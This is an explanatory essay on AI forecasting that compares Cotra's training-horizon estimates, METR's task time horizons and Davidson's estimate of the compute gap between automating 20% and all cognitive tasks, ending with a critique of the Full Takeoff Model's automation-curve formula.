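Some people expect most of the training to be short-horizon. By learning to predict what comes next, such as the next word, a model would pick up most of the concepts it needs for longer work and require only a little extra training. The effective horizon would then stay near one second. A model that could do everything would need little more training compute than one limited to short tasks, unless the longer tasks also needed a bigger model.

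Others expect the long tasks to account for most of the training compute even if they make up a small share of the examples. Suppose 1% of the examples last a year and the rest last a second. The average example then lasts about 3.7 days, so training takes roughly 300,000 times as much compute as it would with one-second examples alone. That gap is 5.5 OOMs, which would take 11 years to close at half an OOM a year. Cotra leaned towards this view when she began her report but ended up very uncertain.

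A third possibility is that the number of examples falls off exponentially as they get longer. A share q of the data goes to the shortest skills, a share q of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Suppose there are ten horizons, from one second to 1e9 seconds (about 32 years), each ten times longer than the last. If the longest takes all the remaining data, the average in seconds is

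H = q × [1 + 10(1−q) + 10²(1−q)² + … + 10⁸(1−q)⁸] + 10⁹(1−q)⁹.

Cotra gives the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The other two rows below use the same formula.

| q | Effective horizon | Extra compute compared with one-second examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 years | 8.1 OOMs |
| 0.8 | 15 minutes | 3.0 OOMs |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 1.0 OOM |
| 0.95 | 2 seconds | 0.3 OOMs |

Each step up makes the examples ten times longer and multiplies their number by 1−q. If q is below 0.9, the longer examples use most of the compute. At q = 0.8, one example in two million lasts 32 years, and these examples use more than half the compute. A modest disagreement about how well skills carry over from short tasks to longer ones can therefore change the gap by several orders of magnitude. Cotra thought differing intuitions about this were an important reason the people she talked to disagreed about dates.

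### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra's case for medium horizons relied on human feedback, on breaking decisions into short steps and on skills that carry over to longer problems. If predicting people's approval is easier than doing the work, developers could train a small model on a limited number of human judgments and use its predictions as feedback for a much larger model. A model could also reach a decision through many short steps of reasoning and then learn to give the same answer directly, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from its own searches through possible moves.

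Some long-horizon skills may also be simple. Cotra imagined a simulated body that earns a reward only by moving left for 10,000 time steps. Learning to move is the hard part, but feedback on it comes quickly. Learning which way to go has a horizon of 10,000 steps but requires learning only one fact. If one example in 1,000 is about direction and the others last one step each, the average horizon is only about 11 steps. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota used a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes, and its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

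Other work comes in separate episodes of hours or days, such as an investor assessing a new company or a doctor seeing a patient with a new problem. In some long tasks, the model acts only at the beginning, so developers can simulate the consequences without continuing to run the model.

Cotra expected that using these methods would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she found horizons of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. Most of the methods should lower the highest thresholds more than the low ones, which would narrow the gap between them. She also suggested that people could do the parts of a task that a model still couldn't learn. That would make partial automation more valuable without reducing the compute needed for full automation.

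### The 2022 update

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) set a lower threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the tasks in machine-learning research and engineering would probably be enough. If researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI that did this work and made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year.

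The new bar, automating AI development, is a form of partial automation. It should need less training compute, because automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them. AI development also suits short-horizon training, because there is a lot of code to learn from and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in its code. Records of a biology experiment leave out much more of the reasoning.

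Cotra no longer thought the first transformative models would need to be able to learn long, unfamiliar tasks. That ability could come later, after less flexible coding models had greatly sped up AI research. But she had seen little evidence that training for it took less compute than she had expected. Her update therefore gives much less reason to lower the compute requirement for AI that can do all cognitive tasks than for the first transformative models.

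She also gave significant weight to the possibility that scaling language models to roughly brain size would be enough, with a horizon of about one second. With that horizon, the central values in her 2020 formula give 6.5e30 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the figure for a 32-second horizon.

Chinchilla, a 2022 study of language models, could raise the compute requirement. It found that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not to its 0.8 power as Cotra had assumed. A commenter on her post put the best ratio at about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. For 3e14 parameters, that would mean about 14 times as many examples as her formula gives. Another commenter concluded instead that a model much smaller than the brain might reach human level if it had enough data. Chinchilla raises the requirement only if the model's size is set by comparison with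 the brain, an assumption that critics of the anchors reject.

Cotra's median moved from about 2050 to 2040, and her probability by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. The lower threshold explains only part of this shift. She had also underestimated the FLOP a dollar could buy in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten, and she now expected profits from early AI to increase spending on research. Some readers doubted that automating researchers would speed up AI so much, because experiments also need large amounts of compute. If they are right, the lower threshold brings full automation forward by less than she thought.

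### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the similar term *time horizon* for a different quantity. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying professionals to do it. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

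Cotra's H describes feedback during training, whereas METR's figure measures the difficulty of the tasks a finished model can complete, and the two can differ widely. When the best models could do tasks of roughly 15 to 60 minutes, AI Futures Project guessed that perhaps 90% of their training was predicting the next token and another 9% was simple coding problems and short essays.

METR's figures have risen quickly. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

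An AI with a 12-hour horizon may not be able to do half of the 12-hour jobs in an office. The human times are for people new to the project, who are slower than colleagues familiar with it. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and AI does worse on messier work. Results vary even between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

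Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. If that ratio still held, a model with a 12-hour horizon on software would have a horizon of only 7 to 18 minutes on visual computer use. Kwa adds that the estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for recent models.

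### Whether long tasks rule out short horizons

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's "seconds" horizon case. AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is approaching tasks that take a day, yet AGI has not arrived.

This confuses how often a model gets feedback in training with how long a task it can do. In the short-horizon case, feedback every few seconds or minutes would be enough to train a transformative model with around 1e31 FLOP. That doesn't imply that a model becomes transformative once it can do tasks of that length. Nor has anyone clearly tested the short-horizon case at the required scale. Alexander estimates that effective compute grows 10.7 times a year. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, the largest runs of 2026 would then use about 1e29 effective FLOP, two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median.

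If models trained mostly on short examples can do tasks that take hours, that is some evidence that skills learned on short examples carry over to longer work. Success by recent models is weaker evidence, because developers have increasingly trained them with rewards for the outcome of a whole task. Such rewards give slower feedback than next-word prediction.

Alexander also doubts the "years" case, because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. That is a good reason to think AI could do valuable work without completing year-long tasks alone. But even if projects can be split, training a model to learn efficiently may need very long examples, as Cotra argues.

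Evidence from software more directly supports the link between feedback and difficulty. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts much longer time horizons on software work that is easy and cheap to check. But quick checks also help a trained model, which can test its own work and try again, so the advantage may not come entirely from needing less training compute.

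### Task length and training compute

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares METR's 50% horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across the models with data, a tenfold increase in compute goes with tasks about five times longer. For GPT models alone, the tasks are about 3.2 times longer, but that estimate rests on only four data points.

Neither number isolates the effect of compute, because newer models also had better algorithms. Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could do much longer tasks. Task length was more closely related to release date than to compute. The comparison also lacked compute estimates for o1, o3 and several other reasoning models.

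Taken at face value, these slopes imply that going from 12-hour tasks to tasks of one working year (about 2,000 hours) would take another 3.2 to 4.4 OOMs of physical compute. The gap in effective compute would be larger, because the slopes also include an unknown amount of algorithmic progress. Forecasters now depend on this relation; for example, the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI that can take over a company's coding.

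The relation may already have changed. *METR Time Horizons* finds that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning (training by reward) takes up a sizable share of compute. Going from 12-hour tasks to year-long ones would take a little over two years at the tenfold rate and nearly five at the threefold rate.

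## Davidson's 2023 estimate of the gap between 20% and 100% automation

Differences in horizon length are one reason to expect AI to learn some work with much less compute than other work. Davidson combined this with several other kinds of evidence to estimate the *effective FLOP gap*, which is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them.

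Davidson based his estimate of the compute needed for full automation on Cotra's distribution. He moved it up by one order of magnitude (OOM) because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build than AI that transforms the economy. He also cut the chance that the requirement is above the evolution anchor from 10% to 4%. The resulting median is 1e36 FLOP. His best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, so AI that can do 20% of tasks would need 1e32 FLOP. It would need 1e35 FLOP if the gap were 1 OOM, and 1e28 FLOP if the gap were 8 OOMs.

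### Why the gap starts at 20%

Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A figure of 5% would be too low, since AI might reach it through one or two isolated successes such as self-driving vehicles. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so the period of interest would be partly over.

Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. A second calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that the people who had done those tasks move to the other 80%, giving each remaining task 25% more workers (100 ÷ 80 = 1.25). Once capital had grown to match, output would rise by about 25%, or roughly $20 trillion. Davidson thinks the true figure could be half that, because much work has a physical part that AI would not take over, or twice that, because AI might do its share of the work better and in larger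 quantities than people did. Estimates of the whole AI market at the time were $10–100 billion a year, so 20% automation was a long way off by any of these figures.

### Limits from existing models

If an existing model cannot do 20% of tasks, the gap must be smaller than the distance from that model to full automation. The largest training run Davidson knew of was PaLM's, at about 3e24 FLOP. Full automation at 1e36 FLOP would take about 3e11 times as much, so the gap is at most 11.5 orders of magnitude.

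Davidson tightened this limit by judging what larger models could do. After trying GPT-2 and GPT-3 and reading research on how performance improves with scale, he thought that even a training run with 300 times PaLM's compute would fall short of 20% automation. That puts the 20% threshold above 1e27 FLOP and the gap below 9 OOMs.

The *Takeoff speeds report* adds a rougher estimate based on AI's economic value, which seemed to double every two years while the largest training runs grew tenfold. If the AI of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, the value of 1% of cognitive tasks, reaching 20% would take a little over four more doublings. At one OOM of training compute per doubling, the 20% threshold is above 3e28 FLOP, so the gap is below 7.5 OOMs. (The published summary gives 7.5 OOMs as the limit from PaLM alone, which appears to be a mistake.) The economic estimate is weak because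 Davidson did not know how the market figures behind it were produced, and later doublings in value might take more or less than a tenfold increase in compute.

All three limits also depend on the figure of 1e36 FLOP for full automation. If full automation took only 1e30 FLOP, a 20% threshold of 1e27 would leave a gap of 3 OOMs. In his strongest case for slow progress, Davidson notes that the reasoning also works in reverse. Someone confident that the gap is 8 OOMs and that 20% automation takes at least 1e27 FLOP should conclude that full automation takes at least 1e35.

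Larger models have since lowered the limit slightly. The largest training runs of 2026 would use about 1e29 effective FLOP at the growth rate Alexander uses. If those models cannot readily perform 20% of tasks, and full automation takes 1e36, the gap is at most 7 OOMs. Most of Davidson's range is still within that limit.

### Improvement within one kind of task

GPT-3's training run used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-2's. The *Takeoff speeds report* allows a further factor of three for better algorithms, which makes the difference about 300-fold, or 2.5 OOMs. Davidson's impression was that two more improvements of this size would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. That suggests a gap of 5 OOMs. He lowered it to 4 because Chinchilla had shown how to get more improvement from the same increase in compute.

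This is a judgment about how two models feel to use. Davidson acknowledges that people may be poor at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. If so, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger than it seemed, and fewer such steps would be needed.

Go gives a more objective comparison, because players have Elo ratings based on their results against each other. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, so crossing the human range would take four to nine doublings, or roughly 1 to 3 OOMs. But few people are paid to play Go at an intermediate level. If the range starts just below professional level, it is only about 1,400 points wide and takes half as many OOMs to cross.

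Davidson settled on about 5 OOMs for this kind of evidence, higher than either comparison suggests, because mastering one domain is easier than mastering all valuable tasks. A reviewer of his report, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, argues that he should not have used this evidence, because the gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI, not the compute needed to go from poor to excellent play in Go. AI had already surpassed every human at Go when it still could not do many other jobs.

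The reviewer's objection is convincing for Go. It is weaker for language models, because language tasks make up a large part of cognitive work and vary widely in difficulty. But in that case, the useful evidence is the variation among those tasks, which researchers can measure more directly.

### Differences between kinds of task

The researcher Lukas Finnveden extrapolated how well later GPT models would do on a set of language benchmarks as training compute increased. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares how much compute the models would need to score above 90% on each benchmark. Passing 90% on the last benchmark would take about 4 orders of magnitude more compute than on the first if scores rise in a straight line, and about 5 if they follow an S-shaped curve.

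Davidson adjusted this in three steps. He left out one of the benchmarks, text completion, because it is almost the same as what GPT models train on, and this gives about 4 OOMs. Allowing for Chinchilla scaling lowers that to 3. He then added 2 OOMs as a guess, because work in the economy varies much more than a set of language tests, which brings the final estimate to 5 OOMs.

There are good reasons to add to the gap estimated from benchmarks, though how much to add is uncertain. Researchers tend to choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, so the easiest and hardest tasks are missing. Finnveden's extrapolation also left out the benchmark on which models did worst. The reviewer finds the benchmark comparison particularly compelling, but only as a minimum for the gap.

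Training methods also differ in how much compute they need. GPT-1 and AlphaStar were similar in size, with 117 million and 139 million parameters, but GPT-1 took about 1e19 FLOP to train and AlphaStar about 2e23, just over 4 OOMs more. Longer horizons explain part of the difference. AlphaStar's training data were also noisier, and its training involved a league of versions playing each other. If some valuable tasks need reinforcement learning like AlphaStar's while others need only a language model of similar size, the gap would be more than 4 OOMs.

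*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* points out that this difference might add to the spread within each method. If language tasks span 4 OOMs and reinforcement learning adds another 4, the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement-learning task would be 8 OOMs apart. The gap would be that wide only if the tasks at both ends matter economically. The argument also relies on one pair of systems. A developer who starts with a capable language model may need much less reinforcement learning than AlphaStar did.

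Horizon length suggests a gap of similar size. For a model of fixed size, lengthening the horizon from 10 seconds to one month adds 5.4 OOMs of training compute, and lengthening it from one second to one year adds 7.5. *Takeoff speeds report* treats the second case as too extreme, since AI that can do 20% of tasks probably needs some examples longer than one second and AGI might manage with examples shorter than one year. Davidson estimates from this argument that the gap is more than 5 OOMs, but he gives the argument little weight because he thinks the usefulness of horizon length is debatable and does not know whether the two systems would need very different horizons.

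Davidson's estimate can be checked against a more recent one from Kwa, who puts AI's time horizon on software tasks at 40 to 100 times its time horizon on visual computer use. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the visual time horizon by 3.2 to 5, as it did for METR's tasks, AI would need 2.3 to 4 OOMs more compute to do visual tasks as long as the software tasks it can already do. The gap in effective compute would be somewhat larger.

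This is a rough calculation, and better training data might fix poor perception of the screen without much extra compute. But both are computer work, and neither is likely to be the easiest or hardest work people do, so a difference of several OOMs between them makes a total gap of only 1 OOM look unlikely.

### Brain size and intelligence

Estimates based on brain size are much lower. After a few hours of reading studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points, which he rounds to 5 in the published summary. To apply this to AI, he assumes that a brain's computation is proportional to its size and that a model gains as much from being larger as a brain does.

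The first assumption fits estimates of the brain's computation based on its synapse count, such as Epoch AI's, because synapse count in primates seems to grow in proportion to brain volume.

The calculation for a brain ten times larger is as follows.

1. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive increases of 10%, since 1.1^24 ≈ 10.
2. At 5 points each, these add about 120 IQ points. At 4.5 points each, they add about 110.
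3. Davidson guesses that going from an IQ of 45 to one of 155, a difference of 110 points, would take a worker from less than 20% of cognitive tasks to nearly all of them.
4. A model ten times larger would therefore cross the gap.

The extra training compute depends on how much more data the larger model needs. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model ten times larger needs ten times as many examples, so training compute rises with the square of model size and the gap is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). But people with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. If the larger model likewise needed no extra data, training compute would rise only in proportion to its size, and the gap would be 1 OOM.

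The *Takeoff speeds report* also considers a smaller difference in IQ, from 70 to 125, which needs a model only about three times larger.

| IQ range | Increase in model size | Gap if training compute rises with the square of size | Gap if it rises in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 155 | 10× | 2 OOMs | 1 OOM |
| 70 to 125 | About 3× | 1 OOM | 0.5 OOMs |

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this arithmetic. Healthy adult brains differ in size by far less than a factor of ten, so the studies cover only a few of the 24 steps. The studies also report a correlation, which Davidson treats as the effect of size. IQ is a further problem because it measures how people compare with the rest of the population. There is no reason to think that each extra point represents the same increase in the share of tasks someone can do.

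Davidson also compares humans with chimpanzees, a comparison across a larger difference in brain size. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, and Davidson allows another factor of three for a better design, making roughly a tenfold difference in total. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of cognitive tasks even after generations of breeding for work, a tenfold increase is enough to cross the gap. That again gives 2 OOMs of training compute if training data grow with model size and 1 OOM if they do not.

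A comparison with rats gives a wider gap. Their brains are about 100 times smaller than human ones, or effectively 1,000 times smaller after allowing for differences in brain design. If rats bred for the purpose could do 20% of tasks, the gap would be 4 to 6 OOMs. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, but nobody knows what share of office work either animal could learn to do.

Some evidence suggests that animals with larger brains spend longer learning. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares the ages at which different species reach a particular stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist. Cats, with 250 million neurons in the cortex, reach it at two weeks. Humans, with 16.3 billion, reach it at eight months, so they have about 65 times as many neurons and take about 17 times as long. This supports letting training data grow with brain size when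 comparing species, though by less than Chinchilla's rule implies. The reviewer knows of no such evidence within a species and thinks the IQ argument should use the lower figures in the table.

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a more general argument by Yudkowsky that the range of human ability is narrow. By measures such as the number of neurons, mice and chimpanzees are very far apart, while an average person and Einstein are almost the same. An AI that improves steadily might therefore take a long time to get from a mouse's ability to a chimpanzee's, but pass quickly from an average person's to Einstein's.

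These comparisons all place minds on a single scale of intelligence. But a pocket calculator, which has almost no general ability, can multiply two seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. AI can likewise do some jobs long before it matches people overall. Primates with larger brains might overtake humans at nearly everything at once because their brains work much like ours, but this is less likely for a machine with a different design. Davidson accepts this objection and raises his best guesses to about 3 OOMs for the animal evidence and 2 to 3 for the human evidence. The reviewer would go further and use both kinds of evidence only to set a minimum for the gap.

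### Uneven strengths and bottlenecks within jobs

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects a wide gap mainly because AI's strengths are uneven. AI can memorise huge amounts of information, and it does not sleep or get bored. It is also better suited to tasks that resemble its training, such as predicting text, than to tasks that require transferring skills from simulation to the physical world. Evolution shaped the human brain very differently, so people may have large advantages in some kinds of work. AI's strengths might therefore let it do 20% of tasks while it is still far from able to do the rest.

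It is hard to automate only part of a job. The tasks in most jobs depend on one another, and firms have arranged them for one person who knows the whole context. Reorganising the work so that a machine can do a fifth of it usually takes decades. Davidson's definition allows firms only a year to adapt, so a model may have the skill for many tasks that it doesn't yet count as readily able to perform.

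The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a simple model in which there are 100 basic tasks and every job uses 90 of them. Because of the practical difficulties, firms can partly automate a job only when AI can do at least 80 of its 90 tasks. AI learns the 100 tasks one at a time in random order, so it can do 80 of a typical job's tasks once it has learned about 89 of the 100 (90% of 89 is about 80). Nearly all partial automation happens while AI is learning the last 11 tasks, and full automation follows soon after. Even if the compute thresholds for the 100 tasks were spread over many OOMs, the gap would cover only the last few thresholds.

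How much this narrows the gap depends on which tasks AI can do first. If the first 20% of tasks include many whole jobs, or parts of jobs that firms can easily separate, firms can hand them to AI quickly and the gap stays wide. If they consist of a fifth of every job, few firms could use the AI within a year, and the 20% threshold would be much closer to the threshold for full automation. Davidson cites a 2018 study by Erik Brynjolfsson whose results are closer to the second case. It found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning but few are fully automatable.

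Under this argument, the gap also depends partly on the pace of progress. If crossing it took several decades, firms would have time to reorganise and could use weaker AI. Davidson expects crossing even a large gap to take less than 20 years, so he thinks the bottlenecks will matter. The reviewer objects that a delay in adopting AI differs from a smaller difference in training compute. Both shorten the period between partial and full automation, but events might unfold completely differently. The reviewer would prefer to model the delays directly.

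### How the evidence becomes a best guess of 4 OOMs

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Estimate of the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of existing AI | Tightens the upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
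| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size in animals | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Brain size in humans | Best guess 2–3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller gap, no figure | 4 |

Davidson used a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table as one guide. A simple version, which averages the five rows that give a size for the gap and counts "more than 5" as 5, gives 4.2 OOMs, close to his best guess of 4. But the weights and many of the figures are his own judgments. Bottlenecks within jobs have one of the highest weights but no figure, so their effect on the overall estimate is also a judgment.

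Davidson would not be surprised by a gap as small as 1 OOM or as large as 8. He thinks a gap of less than about 2 OOMs is hard to reconcile with AI's uneven strengths and with how slowly existing models improved as compute grew. He also thinks a gap of much more than 5 OOMs is hard to reconcile with the effect of brain size on intelligence. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give a slightly lower median of 3 to 4 OOMs, with the same range.

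*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* disputes the averaging. If several arguments each show that the gap is at least a certain size, the gap must be at least as large as the largest of those minimums, and averaging in the smaller ones makes the estimate too low. For example, if one argument shows that a journey is at least 100 miles and another shows that it is at least 300, the estimate should be at least 300 miles, not the average of 200. Dropping the evidence from within single domains and using brain size only as a minimum gives an estimate of 5 OOMs or more, before any allowance for bottlenecks.

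This criticism seems right about the brain comparisons, which Davidson says underestimate the gap. It does not show that the final estimate should be above 4 OOMs, because bottlenecks could reduce the gap by an OOM or more. The reviewer thought Davidson's estimate was probably too small, but also that full automation might come much sooner than Davidson expected. A new technique, like the discovery that models reason better when they write out their steps, might suddenly let AI do the remaining tasks. Davidson's framework cannot represent such a jump well.

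The reviewer also questions whether the gap stays the same as algorithms improve. Effective compute is calculated as if a better algorithm saved the same proportion of FLOP at every scale. But in one 2021 comparison, the advantage of transformers (the design behind GPT models) over an older kind of network grew as training runs got larger. By those figures, a gap of 4 OOMs with the older network would be only about 3.4 OOMs with transformers. If later algorithms have advantages that also grow with scale, they will narrow the gap in physical compute between 20% and 100% automation as well as reduce the total needed.

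Davidson's estimate of the gap also depends on how much compute he assumes full automation requires. A low requirement would be only slightly above the compute used for existing models, which leaves little room for a gap. A very high requirement suggests that the hardest tasks need long-horizon training or some other compute-intensive method, while many easier tasks do not. The table lists the gaps from his full report and summary, with the 20% threshold each implies.

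| Compute for 100% of tasks | Effective FLOP gap | Implied compute for 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1e30 | 2–3 OOMs | 1e27 to 1e28 |
| 1e33 | 3 OOMs | 1e30 |
| 1e36 | 4 OOMs | 1e32 |
| 1e39 | 6 OOMs | 1e33 |

In this table, the requirement for full automation varies by 9 OOMs, compared with only 5 or 6 for 20% automation. When Davidson's simulation draws both quantities at random, it rejects combinations in which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy. This removes many of the large gaps that would otherwise be paired with low requirements. The median gap in the simulation is therefore 3.3 OOMs, a factor of about 2,000 rather than 10,000.

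## The full automation curve and the assumptions in its code

The effective FLOP gap sets only two points on the automation curve. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and all of them at 1e36. A simulation of how AI develops needs the rest of the curve, because AI that does 5% or 50% of the work also affects the economy and speeds up research.

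Davidson calls his simulation the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where visitors can change the model's inputs and see the results. The code is public in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, a repository labeled as a work in progress on its front page.

The date of an event that Davidson calls "wake up" depends on the lower end of the curve, well below the 20% threshold. He assumes that once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, investors and governments recognise its economic potential and start increasing their spending faster. Annual growth in hardware research investment, for example, rises from about 4% to about 17%.

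### From two numbers to a curve

The formula starts from the compute needed for 100% of tasks, called *top*, and the effective FLOP gap. It then calculates

unit = gap^(1/7)

and divides top by a power of unit to get each of the other thresholds. With a gap of 4 OOMs, unit is about 3.7. With a gap of 7 OOMs, it is exactly 10. The table applies the formula to both cases.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | Formula | top = 1e36, gap = 1e4 | top = 1e39, gap = 1e7 |
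|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 1e36 | 1e39 |
| 50% | top ÷ unit^4 | 5e33 | 1e35 |
| 20% | top ÷ unit^7 | 1e32 | 1e32 |
| 10% | top ÷ unit^8.5 | 1.4e31 | 3.2e30 |
| 5% | top ÷ unit^9.5 | 3.7e30 | 3.2e29 |
| 0% | top ÷ unit^10.5 | 1e30 | 3.2e28 |

The 0% row is the point just before AI can do its first task. Between rows, the model interpolates linearly on a logarithmic scale of training compute. In the first case, the 20% threshold is 1 OOM below 1e33 FLOP and 1.7 OOMs below the 50% threshold. On that scale, 1e33 FLOP is therefore 58% of the way from the 20% threshold to the 50% threshold, so AI trained with that much compute can do about 37% of tasks.

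The first 20% of tasks always takes half as many OOMs as the remaining 80%, because the exponents differ by 3.5 below the 20% threshold and by 7 above it. With Davidson's best guesses, the first task and the 20% point are 2 OOMs apart, and the 20% and 100% points are 4 OOMs apart. But he has also said he expects the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as big as that from 20% to 100%. Stretching the lower part of the curve to match this brings full automation forward by a little over two years in the model.

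There is some reason to prefer the stretched version. The best-guess curve starts at 1e30 FLOP, but Alexander's growth rate puts the largest models of 2026 at roughly 1e29, so the curve implies that those models could not readily perform any of the tasks on the list. If going from 1% to 20% took 4 orders of magnitude, AI would have reached 1% at 1e28.

The best-guess curve is surprisingly steep at the upper end, with AI able to do 90% of tasks at 3.5e35 FLOP and all of them with less than three times as much compute. Someone might expect a few jobs to be far harder than the rest, perhaps because they need training examples that each take years to complete. Adjusting top or the gap to represent that view would also move the thresholds for many easier tasks.

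### Why a harder top makes the first tasks easier

A critic who examined the code found it odd that the formula ties the compute threshold for the easiest tasks to the threshold for the hardest. Suppose a forecaster believes that larger language models will be enough to automate 20% of tasks, then becomes convinced that full automation needs much larger reinforcement-learning runs than she thought. If she raises `top`, the training compute needed for full automation, from 1e36 to 1e39, she also has to raise the gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 7 to keep the 20% threshold at 1e32.

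The formula now gives easy tasks lower thresholds, although she has learned nothing about them. The start of the curve falls from 1e30 to 3.2e28, and wake-up comes about 2.5 years earlier. Investment then speeds up sooner, so 20% automation also arrives earlier, although its threshold hasn't changed.

The exponents determine the size of the effect. If the 20% threshold stays fixed, each OOM added to the gap lowers the 10% threshold by 0.21 OOMs, the 5% threshold by 0.36 and the start of the curve by 0.5. In this example, the 6% threshold, where wake-up happens, falls from 4.9e30 to 5e29, or almost exactly one OOM. Effective compute would take 2.5 years to grow by that much at 0.4 OOMs a year, which is close to the initial growth rate Cotra expected.

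Wake-up can come earlier even if the forecaster decides that 20% automation is harder too. If she starts with a top of 3e29 and a gap of 2 OOMs, the 20% threshold is 3e27. Raising top to 1e33 and the gap to 5 OOMs increases the 20% threshold to 1e28, but the formula lowers the 6% threshold from about 6.6e26 to 2.3e26.

Davidson uses one gap to describe how widely tasks are spread. In response to the criticism, he suggested that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% threshold, they should also be more bunched below it, other things being equal. This is a sensible default when the reason for changing the gap applies to all tasks. For example, evidence that AI's strengths are more uneven than expected should widen the whole curve.

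But the reply doesn't address the critic's example, because a new belief about reinforcement learning concerns only the hardest tasks. The formula gives the same result for either reason for widening the gap. A user of the website who changes only top and the gap may therefore get an earlier wake-up without intending to change any assumption about the first 6% of tasks.

### An alternative curve

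The critic rewrote the formula so that changes above the 20% threshold no longer affect tasks below it. The lower thresholds become fixed fractions of the 20% threshold, and the 50% threshold becomes a weighted average of the 20% and 100% thresholds. The critic chose the numbers to reproduce the original curve when top is 1e36 and the gap is 4 orders of magnitude.

| Share of tasks | Alternative formula | top = 1e39, gap = 1e7 |
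|---|---|---|
| 100% | top | 1e39 |
| 50% | 0.00508 × top + 0.99492 × (top ÷ gap) | 5.1e36 |
| 20% | top ÷ gap | 1e32 |
| 10% | 0.139 × (top ÷ gap) | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 0.0373 × (top ÷ gap) | 3.7e30 |
| 0% | 0.01 × (top ÷ gap) | 1e30 |

The critic tested both curves on two scenarios. In one, the forecaster makes the same change as before, adding 3 OOMs to the requirement for full automation while keeping the 20% threshold fixed. With the original formula, going from 20% to 100% automation takes about 8.6 years. With the alternative, it takes 11 years, and the early milestones stay where they were.

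In the other story, the forecaster comes to believe that AI will reach 20% automation at about 1e32 FLOP, roughly 7 OOMs above GPT-4, and that an algorithmic trick like chain-of-thought prompting will then be enough to automate everything else. Top falls to 1e32 and the gap shrinks to almost nothing.

In the original formula, a gap of 1 makes `unit` equal to 1, so all the thresholds are at 1e32 FLOP, and AI goes from doing none of the listed tasks to doing all of them at that level. Wake-up comes three years later than in the best-guess case, since 6% automation now takes 1e32 FLOP instead of 4.9e30. Full automation comes only a little over a year earlier, although it needs 10,000 times less compute, and the passage from 20% to 100% takes just over nine months. With the alternative curve, wake-up comes at the same time as in the best-guess case and full automation comes 3.4 years earlier.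 The passage from 20% to 100% takes about a tenth of a year longer than with the original formula.

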